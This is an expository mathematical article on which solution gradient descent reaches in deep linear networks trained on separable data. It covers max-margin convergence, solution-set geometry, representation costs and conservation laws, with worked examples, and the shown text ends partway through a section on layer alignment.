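# Which solution gradient descent reaches in a deep linear network trained on separable data

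## Deep linear networks, separable data and convergence in direction

A neural network passes an input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of adjustable numbers, the weights, and then usually applies some nonlinear function. A deep linear network leaves the nonlinear functions out. Its input $x$ meets $L$ weight matrices in turn, and the output is

$$W_L W_{L-1}\cdots W_2 W_1\,x .$$

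The weight matrices multiply into a single matrix, the end-to-end map $W_L\cdots W_1$, so the network computes a linear function however deep it is. With one output, this map is a vector $w$, and the network outputs $w\cdot x$.

The extra layers therefore add nothing to what the network can compute, and theorists study them for their effect on training. A deep linear network is over-parameterised, meaning that it has more weights than its function needs, so many settings of the weights produce the same map. For example, two layers of one weight each compute $6x$ with the weights 2 and 3, but also with 1 and 6, or with −12 and −½. With these extra weights, a loss (the number that training tries to make small) may be convex, or bowl-shaped, as a function of $w$ but not as a function of the weights. *Lecture Notes on Linear Neural Networks* (Cohen and Razin, 2024) gives a short proof. When all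 the weights of a network with at least two layers are zero, the whole gradient is zero, because the derivative with respect to any one layer contains the other layers as factors. A convex function is at its minimum wherever its gradient is zero, but the zero map generally does not minimise the loss, so the loss cannot be convex in the weights. Linear networks often serve as a stand-in for practical deep learning because the functions they compute are trivial but training them is not.

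### The prediction task

The training data are points $x_i$ with labels $y_i=\pm1$, and the network classifies a point by the sign of $w\cdot x$. It saves trouble to fold each label into its point and write $z_i=y_ix_i$. Then $w$ gets point $i$ right exactly when $w\cdot z_i>0$, and the data are separable if some $w$ gets every point right. Training minimises

$$\mathcal L(w)=\sum_i \ell(w\cdot z_i),$$

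where $\ell$ is the exponential loss $\ell(u)=e^{-u}$ or the logistic loss $\ell(u)=\log(1+e^{-u})$. For large $u$ the two nearly coincide, and the large-$u$ tail turns out to be the part that matters. Gradient descent changes all the weights at once by a small step against the gradient of the loss, with a step size $\eta$, and repeats. Gradient flow is the same procedure in the limit of infinitely small steps, so the weights follow a differential equation. It makes for cleaner proofs, and Cohen and Razin note that many of its results carry back to gradient descent proper.

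The task is to predict, from the architecture, data, starting weights and training method, which classifier a training run reaches and which of the many weight settings that produce this classifier the network ends up with. The loss alone cannot determine this, because many solutions fit the data equally well. A training method's implicit bias is its tendency to reach some of these solutions rather than others when no penalty term in the loss favors them.

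### Why "the solution" is a direction

On separable data, no finite weights minimize either loss. Ji and Telgarsky (2018) write in *Risk and parameter convergence of logistic regression* that "the optimum is off at infinity". Both losses are positive everywhere, but as any $w$ that separates the data is multiplied by a larger and larger constant, every $w\cdot z_i$ grows and the loss approaches zero.

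For a single layer one can say more. Let $w_*$ be a separator. Its inner product with the gradient at any $w$ is

$$w_*\cdot\nabla\mathcal L(w)=\sum_i \ell'(w\cdot z_i)\,(w_*\cdot z_i),$$

and every term is negative, since the loss is decreasing and $w_*$ gets every point right. So the gradient is zero nowhere, and gradient descent has no finite place to stop. (A deep network does have finite places with zero gradient, the all-zero weights among them, but they are not minima. The loss still depends on the weights only through $w$, so a run that drives it to zero must still send the weights to infinity.)

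Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, contrasts separable classification with regression. An underdetermined least-squares problem has many finite solutions, and gradient descent from the origin converges to the shortest one. In separable classification, the length of $w$ diverges, but this doesn't affect the classifier, since $w$ and $100w$ assign the same labels. The direction $w/\|w\|$ can still converge. If it does, training converges in direction, and "the solution at convergence" means the limit of $w/\|w\|$.

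Scaling up any separator sends the loss to zero, so gradient descent could in principle keep scaling up the first one it reaches. It is therefore not obvious that the separator's direction should converge to one with any special property.

A small dataset makes the choice concrete. Take $x_1=(1,2,0)$ with label $+1$ and $x_2=(-1,0,-2)$ with label $-1$, so that

$$z_1=(1,2,0),\qquad z_2=(1,0,2).$$

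The directions $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $(1,1,1)/\sqrt3$ all classify both points correctly, but the first assigns the new point $(1,-1,-1)$ the label $+1$, while the other two assign it $-1$. The margin of a direction is the smallest $w\cdot z_i$ divided by the Euclidean norm of $w$, which is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest point. The three margins are 1, $\sqrt2\approx1.41$ and $\sqrt3\approx1.73$, in that order.

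No direction beats the third. To see this, rescale each candidate $w$ so that its smallest $w\cdot z_i$ equals 1. The margin is then $1/\|w\|$, and the largest margin belongs to the shortest vector that satisfies

$$w\cdot z_i\ge1\quad\text{for every } i .$$

This is the hard-margin support vector machine, a classical method of classification, and its solution is unique. (If two different vectors tied for shortest, their midpoint would satisfy the constraints too and be shorter.) For the example dataset write $w=(a,b,c)$. The constraints are $a+2b\ge1$ and $a+2c\ge1$. Swapping $b$ and $c$ swaps the constraints, so the unique solution has $b=c$, and the constraints must hold with equality or the vector could shrink. Putting $a=1-2b$ leaves

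$$\|w\|^2=(1-2b)^2+2b^2=1-4b+6b^2,$$

which is smallest at $b=1/3$. The max-margin vector is therefore $(1/3,1/3,1/3)$, with length $1/\sqrt3$ and margin $\sqrt3$. Both data points attain the smallest $w\cdot z_i$, which makes both of them support vectors.

### The one-layer theorem

Gradient descent on a single layer finds exactly this vector's direction. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that on separable data the weights after $t$ steps have the form

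$$w(t)=\hat w\,\log t+\rho(t),$$

where $\hat w$ is the max-margin vector and the remainder $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost every dataset. The loss has to be smooth, decreasing and exponential in its tail, and the step size has to be below a threshold set by the data. The starting point can be anything. Since $\log t$ grows without limit and the remainder does not, $w(t)/\|w(t)\|$ converges to $\hat w/\|\hat w\|$. *Where* the run starts can affect the remainder but not the limiting direction.

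The reason lies in how the gradient weighs the points. With the exponential loss each step moves $w$ along

$$\sum_i e^{-w\cdot z_i}\,z_i .$$

Suppose $w$ has grown to length 10 along a direction $u$, and two points have $u\cdot z$ equal to 1 and 2. Their coefficients are $e^{-10}$ and $e^{-20}$, so the farther point contributes about 1/22,000 as much as the nearer one, and this fraction shrinks as $w$ grows. Late in training, only the support vectors move the weights appreciably. Their total contribution eventually outgrows the starting weights, so the limiting direction must be a combination of support vectors with non-negative coefficients. Those are the first-order (KKT) conditions of the shortest-vector problem above, which is convex, so a vector that meets them solves it. In the example, $\hat w=\tfrac16z_1+\tfrac16z_2$.

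The same formula shows that gradient descent does not keep the direction of the first separator it finds. At $w=s\,(1,0,0)$ both points have $w\cdot z_i=s$, and the step is along $e^{-s}(z_1+z_2)=e^{-s}(2,2,2)$. So $w$ cannot keep growing along $(1,0,0)$, because every step tilts it towards $(1,1,1)$. The logarithmic growth also follows from this formula. If $w\approx\hat w\log t$, a support vector has $w\cdot z_i\approx\log t$ and a coefficient of about $e^{-\log t}=1/t$, and steps of size $1/t$ add up to about $\log t$.

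This sketch assumes that the direction converges, but the full proof does not. Soudry and colleagues substitute $\hat w\log t+\rho(t)$ into the update and show that the leading $1/t$ terms cancel, leaving increments of $\rho$ whose sum is finite. The exceptions to "almost every dataset" are degenerate cases in which some support vector has coefficient zero in $\hat w$. In those cases $\rho(t)$ can grow like $\log\log t$, which is too slow to change the limiting direction.

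Later work loosened the conditions. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2023) shows that with the logistic loss, the max-margin bias holds for any constant step size, including steps so large that the loss rises and falls during training. *A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks* (2020) derives the same max-margin direction for fully connected networks with several layers.

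The separability assumption is harder to drop. If the two classes overlap so that every nonzero $w$ gets some point wrong, Ji and Telgarsky show that the loss has a unique finite minimiser and gradient descent converges to it. When only part of the data is separable, the weights follow a ray, growing along the max-margin direction of that part from an offset that the rest of the data determines. The classifiers above have no intercept, so the boundary passes through the origin. Appending a constant 1 to every input adds an intercept $b$, but the max-margin problem in the theorem then minimises $\|w\|^2+b^2$. The textbook support vector machine leaves out $b^2$, and as Soudry and colleagues point out, the two solutions differ.

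### How slowly the direction settles

The loss falls quickly by comparison. Bao (2026), in *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics*, shows this for gradient flow on the exponential loss, averaged over points of length at most 1. If the data have maximum margin $\gamma$, the norm of the gradient lies between $\gamma\mathcal L$ and $\mathcal L$. The loss decreases at a rate equal to the square of that norm, which is between $\gamma^2\mathcal L^2$ and $\mathcal L^2$. Integrating these bounds shows that the loss shrinks like $1/t$.

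The direction converges more slowly. The theorem gives a main term of size $\log t$ plus a remainder of roughly constant size, so dividing by the norm leaves an error of order $1/\log t$. Soudry and colleagues prove that this rate is tight. They also bound the shortfall in margin by a multiple of $1/\log t$, the rate that *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (2026) still lists for plain gradient descent.

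On the example dataset one can watch this happen exactly. Start gradient flow with the exponential loss at $w(0)=(3,0,0)$, which is a correct classifier with margin 1. Split the start into two pieces,

$$(3,0,0)=(1,1,1)+(2,-1,-1).$$

The second piece is at right angles to both $z_1$ and $z_2$. Every gradient is a combination of those two vectors, so training never touches it. The first piece grows, and solving the differential equation gives

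$$w(t)=\hat w\,\log(e^3+6t)+(2,-1,-1).$$

The piece $(2,-1,-1)$ is still there in full at any later time. Training only outgrows it, as the following values show.

| Time $t$ | Loss | Angle to the max-margin direction | Margin (best possible 1.73) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 54.7° | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.0032 | 33.4° | 1.45 |
| $10^4$ | $3.3\times10^{-5}$ | 21.1° | 1.62 |
| $10^6$ | $3.3\times10^{-7}$ | 15.2° | 1.67 |
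| $10^{12}$ | $3.3\times10^{-13}$ | 8.2° | 1.71 |

Reducing the angle from 15 degrees to 8 takes a million times as long as all the training before it. The margin does better than the general bound requires, because the leftover component is orthogonal to both data points and only adds length. Starting at the origin would leave no such component, and the direction would be right from the first instant. The starting point therefore heavily affects the constant in front of $1/\log t$, but not the limit.

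The direction of $w$ changes more in the first hundred units of time than in the next million, and this seems to be typical. Bao splits the motion of $w$ into growth and rotation. The rotation speed is the component of the gradient perpendicular to $w$ divided by the current norm of $w$, so rotation slows as the gradient shrinks and the norm grows. In Bao's simulations, $w$ does most of its turning early, while its norm is still growing slowly. Bao also proves that $w$ roughly aligns with the limit direction well before the asymptotic rate would suggest, but only to within a fixed error that depends on the data. We can therefore know the limit without knowing how close practical training comes to it.

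The growth in norm can raise the validation loss even as the classifier improves, which can mislead anyone monitoring a run. If the max-margin classifier gets even one held-out point wrong, the loss on that point grows as $w$ lengthens, and Soudry and colleagues show that the total validation loss then rises at least as fast as $\log t$. They saw the same pattern in a nonlinear convolutional network trained on CIFAR10, a standard set of small images. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, the validation loss more than doubled, from 0.52 to 1.18, while the validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%.

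## All the weights that give the same classifier

A single layer has exactly one setting of its weights for each $w$, so predicting $w$ also predicts the weights. With more layers, predicting the map is not enough to predict the weights. The solution set of a map $M$ is the set of all weight settings whose product $W_L\cdots W_1$ equals $M$, and it is usually very large.

Take a network with 3 inputs, two hidden layers of 4 neurons each and one output, and ask it to compute the max-margin vector of the example dataset, $\hat w=(1/3,1/3,1/3)$. Setting A does this by copying the input through the hidden layers and averaging at the end:

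$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_2=I,\qquad W_3=(\tfrac13,\tfrac13,\tfrac13,0).$$

Setting B computes the average in the first layer and passes it through the other two. The first row of $W_1$ is $\hat w$ and the rest are zeros, $W_2$ has a 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere, and $W_3$ is $(1,0,0,0)$. The two networks give the same output on every input, even though the hidden neurons of A carry the whole input and those of B carry only one number.

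### Changing the hidden coordinates

The easiest way to produce new solutions from an old one is to insert an invertible matrix $G$ and its inverse between two layers. Since

$$W_2W_1=(W_2G^{-1})(GW_1),$$

replacing $W_1$ by $GW_1$ and $W_2$ by $W_2G^{-1}$ changes the weights and leaves the map alone. In a deeper network each hidden layer $j$ can have its own matrix $G_j$, and then $W_j$ becomes $G_jW_jG_{j-1}^{-1}$, with $G_0$ and $G_L$ equal to the identity. In effect $G_j$ picks new coordinates for the output of layer $j$. Taking $G$ to be a large multiple of the identity makes $W_1$ huge and $W_2$ tiny, so the solution set extends to infinity.

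These changes cannot produce every solution, because multiplying a matrix by an invertible matrix does not change its rank. In setting A, $W_1$ has rank 3 and $W_2$ has rank 4, while in setting B both have rank 1, so no choice of $G_1$ and $G_2$ turns A into B. The changes also preserve the rank of any product of consecutive layers, such as $W_2W_1$.

Two weight settings with equal ranks still can't always be turned into each other by changing coordinates in the hidden layers. The matrix $GW_1$ sends to zero exactly the inputs that $W_1$ does, so a first layer of rank 2 that discards the direction $(1,1,-2)$ cannot become one that discards $(-2,1,1)$. This holds even though both directions are perpendicular to $\hat w$ and either network can go on to compute $\hat w$. If coordinates can also change at the input and the output, two weight settings can be turned into each other exactly when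 their corresponding layers, and corresponding products of consecutive layers, have the same ranks (Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi, 2024, *Geometry of the Fibers of the Multiplication Map*).

Orthogonal changes, in which $G$ is a rotation or reflection so that $G^{-1}=G^T$, are a much smaller family with two further properties. They preserve the total squared norm of the weights, $\sum_j\|W_j\|_F^2$, where the squared Frobenius norm $\|W\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $W$. They also commute with gradient descent, meaning that if two runs start from weights that differ by an orthogonal change, they differ by the same change after every step and so compute the same map throughout. To see why for two layers, let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the map. The gradient with respect to $W_1$ is $W_2^Tg$ before the change and $(W_2G^{-1})^Tg=G^{-T}W_2^Tg$ after it. The new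 gradient is $G$ times the old one when $G^{-T}=G$, that is, when $G$ is orthogonal.

A general invertible change does not guarantee this. With two layers of one weight each, $a$ and $b$, the product $ab$ changes under gradient flow at a speed proportional to $a^2+b^2$. The settings $(2,3)$ and $(1,6)$ both compute $6x$ and so have the same loss, but the product changes nearly three times as fast at $(1,6)$, where $a^2+b^2$ is 37, as at $(2,3)$, where it is 13.

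### The dimension of the solution set

With one output and $w\neq0$, the solution set is a smooth surface whose dimension is the number of weights minus $d$, the number of inputs.

The proof needs only the first layer. Write $a=W_L\cdots W_2$ for the product of all the later layers, which is a row vector. It cannot be zero, since $aW_1=w^T\neq0$. Now suppose we want to move the map by some small vector $u$. Adding

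$$\Delta W_1=\frac{a^Tu^T}{\|a\|^2}$$

to $W_1$ changes the product by $a\,\Delta W_1=u^T$, which is exactly the wanted move. So at every solution, small changes of the weights can push the map in all $d$ directions. The equation $W_L\cdots W_1=w^T$ then consists of $d$ independent constraints, and by the implicit function theorem each of them removes one dimension.

The network with widths 3, 4, 4 and 1 has $12+16+4=32$ weights. The equation for $w$ imposes 3 constraints and leaves a 29-dimensional solution set. Adding hidden neurons increases this dimension, because the number of weights grows while the number of constraints stays at 3.

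The same argument shows where the gradient of the loss can vanish. If small changes to the weights can move $w$ in any direction, then the gradient with respect to the weights is zero only when the gradient with respect to $w$ is also zero. Trager, Kohn and Bruna (2019), in *Pure and Spurious Critical Points*, conclude that with one output and a smooth convex loss, weights with zero gradient either compute the zero map or minimise the loss globally. In this setting the loss has no finite minimiser because the data are separable, so all finite weights with zero gradient compute $w=0$.

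The hidden widths determine whether the surface is connected. Trager and colleagues prove that for a map of the largest rank the network allows, the solution set has $2^k$ connected pieces, where $k$ is the number of hidden layers whose width equals that rank. With one output and $w\ne0$ the rank is 1, so $k$ counts the hidden layers with a single neuron. In the smallest case, $ab=6$, the solutions form a hyperbola with two branches, one containing $(2,3)$ and $(1,6)$ and the other containing $(-12,-\tfrac12)$. The 29-dimensional set of the larger network is connected because neither hidden layer has width 1.

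*The Geometry of the Set of Equivalent Linear Neural Networks* (Shewchuk and Bhattacharya, 2024) divides a solution set by rank into finitely many smooth manifolds of different dimensions, called strata. In the worked network, the largest stratum contains the solutions in which $W_1$ has rank 3 and $W_2$ has rank 4. An invertible change of hidden coordinates can turn any of these solutions into any other, because each can be put in the form of setting A. These solutions make up the whole set except for a part of lower dimension.

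The rank-one solutions, such as setting B, belong to that thin remainder and form a set of dimension $4+7+4-1=14$. The first layer has rank one and its rows must combine to $w$, so it must be $p\,w^T$ for some vector $p$ of 4 numbers. The middle layer, a rank-one $4\times4$ matrix, has 7 free numbers, the last layer has 4, and one equation fixes the overall scale. A randomly chosen solution would almost never be rank-one. But every rank-one solution is a limit of full-rank solutions, so weights can approach one without any layer losing rank on the way.

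### Several outputs and maps of low rank

The solution set can have points where it is not smooth, such as creases or crossings. The smallest example is again the pair of single weights, this time with $ab=0$. The solutions are the two coordinate axes, which cross at the origin. With one output, such points occur only when the map is zero, but with several outputs they can also occur when the map is useful but has low rank.

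Consider two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs, and the map $M=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$. There are 8 weights and 4 equations. If $W_2=M$ and $W_1=I$, small changes of the weights push the product in all 4 directions, and the solution set is locally a smooth 4-dimensional surface. The choice $W_2=W_1=M$ also gives the right product, since $M^2=M$. But there a small change of the weights moves the product by

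$$\Delta W_2\,M+M\,\Delta W_1 ,$$

to first order, and the bottom right entry of this matrix is always zero. The weights can push the product in only 3 directions. Trager and colleagues give an example with the same two counts, 4 and 3, for two factorisations of one rank-one map.

This happens because $\det W_2\det W_1=\det M=0$, so at least one layer must be singular. The solutions with a singular $W_1$ form one 4-dimensional sheet, and those with a singular $W_2$ form another. The sheets cross along a 3-dimensional set where both layers have rank 1, which includes $W_2=W_1=M$.

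Trager and colleagues give a general test for networks whose hidden layers are all at least as wide as the smaller of the input and output. The weights can move the map in every direction exactly when, at each hidden layer, either the product of the layers after it has rank equal to the number of outputs, or the product of the layers up to it has rank equal to the number of inputs. With one output and $w\neq0$, this condition always holds because the product of the later layers is a nonzero row vector, which has rank 1. It also holds for a map with several outputs if the map's rank equals the smallest width in the network, and Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi show that the set of weights giving such a map is smooth. At lower rank, whether the condition holds can depend on which of those weights one considers.

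Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi also give the dimension at any rank. For a map of rank $r$, subtract $r$ from every width and let $C_0$ be the number of dimensions that the condition "the product is zero" removes in the smaller network. The solution set of the original map then has

$$C_0+r\,(d_0+d_L-r)$$

fewer dimensions than there are weights, where $d_0$ and $d_L$ are the numbers of inputs and outputs. With one output and $r=1$, the smaller network has no outputs left, so $C_0=0$ and the formula returns $d$. For the two-by-two example the smaller network is $ab=0$, so $C_0=1$, and the total is $1+3=4$.

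The dimension refers to the largest piece, and the pieces can differ in dimension. The zero map with widths 2, 2 and 2 has three pieces. Two of them, $W_1=0$ and $W_2=0$, each have dimension 4. The third consists of the pairs of singular matrices with product zero and has dimension 5.

Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi call these singularities mild, in a sense that comes from Bayesian statistics. Near a smooth solution set with $C$ fewer dimensions than there are weights, the volume of weights whose product lies within squared distance $\varepsilon$ of the target shrinks like $\varepsilon^{C/2}$. Near a singular set, the exponent can be smaller, meaning that unexpectedly many weights give a product that close to the target. For deep linear networks, the volume still shrinks like $\varepsilon^{C/2}$, up to logarithmic factors.

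### The least norm that produces a map

The solutions differ in size as well as in rank. Setting A has total squared norm $3+4+\tfrac13\approx7.33$, and setting B has $\tfrac13+1+1\approx2.33$. A map's representation cost is the smallest total squared norm of any weights that produce it. This cost matters for implicit bias because training on separable data tends to produce weights that are small for the margins they achieve. *Representation Costs of Linear Neural Networks* (Dai, Karzand and Srebro, 2021) gives the cost for the following three cases.

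**One output.** The norm of a product is at most the product of the norms, so $\|w\|\le\prod_j\|W_j\|_F$. The arithmetic mean of the numbers $\|W_j\|_F^2$ is at least their geometric mean. Together,

$$\sum_{j=1}^L\|W_j\|_F^2\;\ge\;L\Big(\prod_{j=1}^L\|W_j\|_F^2\Big)^{1/L}\;\ge\;L\,\|w\|^{2/L}.$$

Some weights attain the bound, so $L\|w\|^{2/L}$ is the least total squared norm of any weights that give $w$. For $\hat w$ and three layers it is $3\,(1/\sqrt3)^{2/3}\approx2.08$, a little less than the total in setting B. This minimum depends on $w$ only through its length. Its value changes with depth, but at every depth it increases with the length of $w$. So among the vectors that satisfy $w\cdot z_i\ge1$ for every data point, the shortest, which is the max-margin vector, has the smallest minimum at any depth.

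**Several outputs.** The length of $w$ gives way to the singular values $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\cdots$ of the map $M$. These are the factors by which $M$ stretches a suitable set of perpendicular input directions, and the number of nonzero ones is the rank. The least total is

$$L\sum_i\sigma_i(M)^{2/L}.$$

For the lower bound, a classical inequality due to Alfred Horn compares the singular values of a product with those of its factors, and the inequality of the means finishes the job for each $i$ separately:

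$$\sum_i\sigma_i(M)^{2/L}\;\le\;\sum_i\prod_{j}\sigma_i(W_j)^{2/L}\;\le\;\sum_i\frac1L\sum_{j}\sigma_i(W_j)^2\;=\;\frac1L\sum_j\|W_j\|_F^2 .$$

Let $M=U\Sigma V^T$, where $U$ and $V$ are orthogonal and $\Sigma$ has the singular values on its diagonal. The weights attain the minimum when the last layer is $U\Sigma^{1/L}$, the first is $\Sigma^{1/L}V^T$, and every layer between them is $\Sigma^{1/L}$. This requires hidden layers at least as wide as the rank of $M$. Shang, Liu and Cheng (2016), in *Unified Scalable Equivalent Formulations for Schatten Quasi-Norms*, construct minimising factors this way to reduce the computation needed to solve low-rank matrix problems.

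Here depth does change how maps rank by the least squared norm of the weights that produce them. For a map with singular values 2 and 0 and one with singular values 1 and 1, the least squared norms per layer are 4 and 2 at depth 1, 2 and 2 at depth 2, and about 1.41 and 2 at depth 4. At depth 2 this per-layer value is the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values, which is convex. Ongie and Parhi (2026), in *Representation Costs in Data Science*, note that beyond depth 2 the least squared norm is no longer convex in $M$, and that its per-layer value tends to the rank of $M$ as the depth grows. Small weights in a very deep network therefore favour maps of low rank, the same maps whose solution sets can be singular. In the two-by-two example above, the crossing point $W_2=W_1=M$ is a least-norm setting.

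**A diagonal network.** In a diagonal linear network with one output, each layer multiplies every coordinate by its own weight, and the network adds up the results at the end. Coordinate $i$ of the map is then a product of $L$ single weights, $w_i=u_{1,i}u_{2,i}\cdots u_{L,i}$. The inequality of the means applies to each coordinate on its own, so the least total is

$$L\sum_i|w_i|^{2/L}.$$

From depth 2 on, this cost depends on the individual coordinates of $w$, not just on its length. In the example dataset, both $(1,0,0)$ and $\hat w$ satisfy $w\cdot z_i=1$ for the two data points, and their costs are as follows.

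| Depth | $(1,0,0)$, either network | $\hat w$, fully connected | $\hat w$, diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.15 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.08 | 4.33 |

In the fully connected network, $\hat w$ always requires a smaller weight norm than $(1,0,0)$. In the diagonal network, the two require the same norm at depth 2, but at depth 3 the longer vector $(1,0,0)$ requires a smaller norm because it needs only one chain of nonzero weights.

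### Which weights have the least norm

For one output there is an explicit list of the weights that attain the minimum. Let $c=\|w\|^{1/L}$, let $v_0=w/\|w\|$ and $v_L=1$, and pick any unit vectors $v_1,\ldots,v_{L-1}$ of the sizes of the hidden layers. Then set

$$W_j=c\,v_jv_{j-1}^T .$$

Each layer projects its input onto $v_{j-1}$ and outputs a multiple of $v_j$, the direction the next layer projects onto. Every inner factor $v_j^Tv_j$ in the product equals 1, so the product is $c^Lv_0^T=w^T$. Each layer has squared norm $c^2$, so the total is $Lc^2=L\|w\|^{2/L}$. Vardi, Shamir and Srebro prove in *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (2021) that weights of this form are optimal, and that gradient flow on a fully connected linear network approaches such weights in direction once the network has classified every point correctly with a loss below 1.

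No other weights reach the minimum, because the minimum requires the inequalities above to be equalities. The two means are equal only if all the layers have the same norm, which must then be $c$. For the product inequality, let $v_j$ be the direction of the row vector $W_L\cdots W_{j+1}$. Equality requires that multiplying this row vector by $W_j$ scale its norm by $\|W_j\|_F$, so $\|v_j^TW_j\|=\|W_j\|_F$. In any orthonormal basis that includes $v_j$, the squared norm of $W_j$ is the sum of $\|u^TW_j\|^2$ over the basis vectors $u$, and the $v_j$ term already equals the whole sum. So $u^TW_j=0$ for every other $u$, and $W_j=v_j(v_j^TW_j)$. By definition $v_j^TW_j$ points along $v_{j-1}$, and its length is $c$.

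The least-norm solutions therefore correspond one to one to the choices of $v_1,\ldots,v_{L-1}$. A unit vector with $n$ entries has $n-1$ degrees of freedom, so in the network with two hidden layers of 4 neurons the set of least-norm solutions has dimension $3+3=6$. The full set of solutions has dimension 29, and requiring only that each layer have rank one would reduce this to 14. Setting B has the directions of a least-norm solution, with $v_1=v_2=(1,0,0,0)$, but its layers have unequal norms. Rescaling all three layers to norm $c\approx0.83$ lowers the total squared norm from 2.33 to 2.08.

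Orthogonal changes of the hidden coordinates connect all of these least-norm solutions, because a rotation or reflection $G_j$ takes $v_j$ to $G_jv_j$, which can be any unit vector. The remaining 6 dimensions are exactly the freedom that the loss, the norm and the gradient descent rule cannot remove, so only the starting weights can determine which of these solutions gradient descent reaches. For an input $x$, the output of hidden layer $j$ is the number $c^j(v_0\cdot x)$ times the fixed direction $v_j$. The classifier determines this number but not the direction, so it doesn't determine which hidden neurons are active.

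A diagonal network has only finitely many least-norm solutions. For each nonzero $w_i$, all $L$ weights in the chain must have size $|w_i|^{1/L}$, so only their signs can vary, and the product of those signs must match the sign of $w_i$. If $w_i=0$, every weight in the chain is zero.

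## What training preserves from the starting weights

Many weight settings compute the same classifier, but gradient flow can reach only some of them from any one start. For each pair of adjacent layers, the matrix

$$\Delta_k=W_{k+1}^TW_{k+1}-W_kW_k^T$$

keeps its starting value throughout training. It measures the imbalance between the two layers, and the weights are balanced when every $\Delta_k$ is zero. On separable data the weights grow without limit while the imbalance stays fixed. In a network with one output, this makes every layer approach rank one, with its output direction matching the input direction of the next layer.

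### The conservation law

Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the end-to-end map, written as a row of $d$ numbers. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to $W_k$ is

$$\Gamma_k=(W_L\cdots W_{k+1})^T\,g\,(W_{k-1}\cdots W_1)^T,$$

where an empty product counts as the identity. Multiplying $\Gamma_{k+1}$ on the left by $W_{k+1}^T$ gives the same matrix as multiplying $\Gamma_k$ on the right by $W_k^T$:

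$$W_{k+1}^T\Gamma_{k+1}=(W_L\cdots W_{k+1})^T\,g\,(W_k\cdots W_1)^T=\Gamma_kW_k^T .$$

Under gradient flow $\dot W_k=-\Gamma_k$, so $W_{k+1}^T\dot W_{k+1}=\dot W_kW_k^T$. Adding each side to its transpose gives the time derivative of $W_{k+1}^TW_{k+1}$ on the left and that of $W_kW_k^T$ on the right. These derivatives are equal, so $\Delta_k$ stays constant.

The same $g$ appears on both sides, so the law holds for any differentiable loss and any data, separable or not. Arora, Cohen and Hazan proved it for fully linear networks. Du, Hu and Lee (2018) later showed in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models* that it holds for any two consecutive layers with no nonlinearity between them.

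The $i$-th diagonal entry of $\Delta_k$ is the sum of the squared weights leaving hidden neuron $i$ minus the sum of the squared weights entering it. Adding up the diagonal, which is taking the trace, gives

$$\|W_{k+1}(t)\|_F^2-\|W_k(t)\|_F^2=\|W_{k+1}(0)\|_F^2-\|W_k(0)\|_F^2 .$$

So the difference between the squared norms of any two layers stays constant during training. For two layers of one weight each, $a$ and $b$, the full conservation law is that $b^2-a^2$ is constant. This difference is 5 at $(2,3)$ and 35 at $(1,6)$, so no run passes through both points, although both compute $6x$. If a run through $(2,3)$ continues until $a=100$, then $b=\sqrt{10005}\approx100.025$, so the weights are nearly equal even though their squares still differ by 5.

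The law holds because changing the coordinates of a hidden layer doesn't change the loss, so the loss gradient is perpendicular to every small change of this kind. For $G=I+\varepsilon S$ with $S$ symmetric, the change in $(W_k,\,W_{k+1})$ is proportional to $(SW_k,\,-W_{k+1}S)$, which is the gradient of $\mathrm{tr}(S\Delta_k)$ up to a constant factor. Gradient flow moves perpendicular to this direction, so $\mathrm{tr}(S\Delta_k)$ stays constant. A hidden layer of 4 neurons has 10 independent choices of $S$, so the network with widths 3, 4, 4 and 1, which has two such layers, has 20 conserved numbers for its 32 weights.

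For two-layer linear networks, *Transformative or Conservative?* (Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré, 2025) shows that, except where the weights are rank-deficient, any quantity that gradient flow conserves on every dataset is locally a function of the entries of $\Delta_1$. Gradient flow can conserve additional quantities on a particular dataset. In the example dataset, $(2,-1,-1)$ is perpendicular to both $z_1$ and $z_2$, so the product of $W_1$ with this vector never changes during training, whatever the network's depth.

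### Balanced starts

Suppose every $\Delta_k$ is zero and there is one output. The last layer is a row, so $W_L^TW_L$ has rank one. This matrix equals $W_{L-1}W_{L-1}^T$, so $W_{L-1}$ also has rank one, and repeating the argument gives the same result for every layer down to $W_1$. These equalities also imply that all layers have the same norm and that each layer's output direction is the next layer's input direction. The weights therefore have exactly the least-norm form $W_j=c\,v_jv_{j-1}^T$. Since the law keeps every $\Delta_k$ at zero, they have this form throughout training.

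Starting weights are rarely exactly balanced in practice, but small ones are nearly balanced. The imbalance is quadratic in the weights, so dividing all the starting weights by 10 divides the imbalance by 100. Cohen and Razin point out that this small imbalance shrinks further relative to the weights as the weights move away from the origin. In *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks*, a survey of training with squared loss, Wendin and Altafini (2025) likewise report that layers starting near the origin have nearly equal singular values throughout training, and normally nearly matching directions.

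### How growth aligns the layers

For other starts, Ji and Telgarsky (2018), in *Gradient descent aligns the layers of deep linear networks*, bound how far each layer can be from rank one. Let $\sigma_k=\|W_k\|_2$ be the largest singular value of $W_k$. The matrix stretches its leading input direction $q_k$ by this factor and sends it to the leading output direction $p_k$. The difference $\|W_k\|_F^2-\sigma_k^2$ is then the squared norm outside the leading direction, and it is zero exactly when the rank is at most one. Their constant depends only on the starting weights:

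$$D=\max_k\|W_k(0)\|_F^2-\|W_L(0)\|_F^2+\sum_{k=1}^{L-1}\|\Delta_k\|_2 .$$

At every time and for every layer,

$$\|W_k\|_F^2-\|W_k\|_2^2\le D .$$

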